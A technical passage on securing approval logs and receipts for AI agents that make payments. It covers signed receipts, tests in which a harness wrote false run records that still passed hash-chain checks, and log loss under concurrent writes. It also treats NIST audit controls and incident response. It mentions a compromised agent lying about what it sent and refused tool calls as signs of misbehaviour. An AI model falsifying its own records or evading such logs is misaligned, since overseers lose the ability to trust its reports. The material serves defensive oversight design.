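An HMAC receipt is of little use in a dispute with an outsider because the company could have made it itself. A receipt from the officer's phone avoids this problem. Kodathala and colleagues describe such receipts from Agent Step-Up, which an auditor can check offline, but none of the ten runtimes they audited produced signed approval records.

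*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt. In the payment example, a compromised agent could lie about what it sent to the bank but couldn't forge the bank's signature. The protocol also encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it to a public log. The protocol requires the bank's cooperation, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their own architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened.

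### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

A log can be false from the start, and a hash chain won't reveal it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the records that a coding agent's harness writes about each run, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The harness left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. All 28 records passed verification because the harness had hashed the false versions.

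Records also had gaps when nobody had interfered with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This and one other problem left tool calls missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs. In an approval chain, the log needs to include refused attempts because they may be the first sign that an agent is misbehaving.

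Checking a record against a second one reveals alterations more reliably than reading it carefully. In a test with 115 altered records and their originals, two language models each detected 49 percent of the alterations. A third detected 85 percent but also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered records. Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model. On another set of runs, comparing the records with this ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

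The agent may keep a log for debugging, but it shouldn't be able to write to the logs of the workflow, the approval application or the executor.

### How honest logs lose records

Jing's 313-case study also measured what happened when several writers added to one log at the same time. For the payment example, the last column of the table gives the calculated chance that the log keeps all three records (the controller's approval, the officer's approval and the payment), if each loss is independent.

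| Simultaneous writers | Records lost | Chance of keeping all three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 74% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 48% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 32% |

With eight writers, about two-thirds of proper payments would have an incomplete record, so an auditor couldn't treat a missing approval as proof of a diversion. Someone who had skipped the treasury officer could plausibly claim the log had lost the approval. If the log also records which approvals have been used, a lost entry could let one approval release two payments.

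Jing got these figures by deliberately writing entries to the log at the same time. When the cases ran one at a time, the log was complete, so a company whose approvals arrive minutes apart might lose very few entries. It would still need to test its own log under its heaviest load.

The repair used a lock to let only one program write at a time, and each program wrote its record in one operation and waited for the disk to save it. Jing then found no lost records with up to eight writers, in five repetitions at each level, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The earlier tests had also left 12 damaged lines, and the software that read the log skipped such lines without warning, so a separate check has to count them. Numbering the entries consecutively would also expose gaps in the middle of the log.

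Shaw's service goes further by saving each decision before returning it. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and a client set to fail closed blocks the action. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with faults including crashes, network failures and a full disk, every decision that reached a client was in the log. The tests used one laptop and didn't include power cuts or a dishonest operator. One customer's log could handle about 58 decisions a second, far more than a treasury department needs.

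The log contained 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer and another 4,548 for which the answer arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry that allows a payment therefore doesn't prove that the payment happened.

### The NIST controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards. As Jing notes, control AU-9 covers protecting audit information, including from unauthorised changes and deletion. One way to apply this control is to prevent the agent from writing to the approval log.

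Control AU-10 covers non-repudiation, which means having evidence that stops people from falsely denying what they did. According to STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation*, the control calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for them, performed an action the organisation has specified. The control's discussion, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, gives approving a procurement request as an example of such an action and notes that digital signatures and message receipts can provide such evidence. The "irrefutable" standard is hard for a phone's signature to meet, because the officer can still say that someone else used the phone.

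Two optional additions to AU-10 concern reviewers. SPARTA's *AU-10(3)* calls for keeping the reviewer's credentials in the chain of custody for the information they reviewed. *AU-10(4)* calls for validating the link between the reviewer's identity and the information before releasing it from one security domain to another, and for taking a chosen action if validation fails. In the payment chain, the executor would do this validation before contacting the bank and would refuse if it failed.

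### Responding to a suspected diversion

If the treasury officer sees payment 4471 on a monthly list and doesn't remember approving it, the company should act before it knows whether the cause was a forged callback, a stolen phone or a memory lapse.

1. Stop the executor and ask the bank to hold or recall the payment. Shaw's system includes kill switches, which let an operator stop an agent or tool at once.
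2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs and the policy history, and give the latest hashes to someone outside the team that runs the system.
3. Revoke the access tokens, the delegates' grants, the resume tokens of waiting requests and any standing approvals. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include each revocation and its cause.
4. Rotate the keys that sign callbacks and the credentials of the approval application. Replace the officer's passkey if the phone is suspect. Keep the old public keys, because auditors need them to check earlier receipts.
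5. Review what ran. Reconcile every payment since the weakness first existed, not just those since the first known diversion, and start from the bank's list.
6. Repair the missing check, test it with messages that should fail, and ask the correct reviewers to approve the waiting payments again.

The executor should stay off until all tokens that the company can't revoke have expired. In the earlier delegation example, that could take five minutes.

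The mismatch in the records can help identify what to repair. An approval missing from the approval application's log suggests a problem with the callback check or its key. Rotating the key helps if somebody stole it, but not if the receiver never checked signatures, as in several of the n8n flaws. An operations manager's approval at the officer's hop suggests a problem with the approver list or the escalation rule. Two payments on one pair of approvals suggest a problem with the executor's record of used approvals.

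A stolen key also casts doubt on old approval receipts, because the thief could have signed and backdated one. An outside transparency log can help. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe it as an append-only register that issues its own receipt for each record it accepts. If the log accepted an approval before the theft, the thief can't have made it with the stolen key. The company should ask the officer to confirm any approval that lacks this proof.
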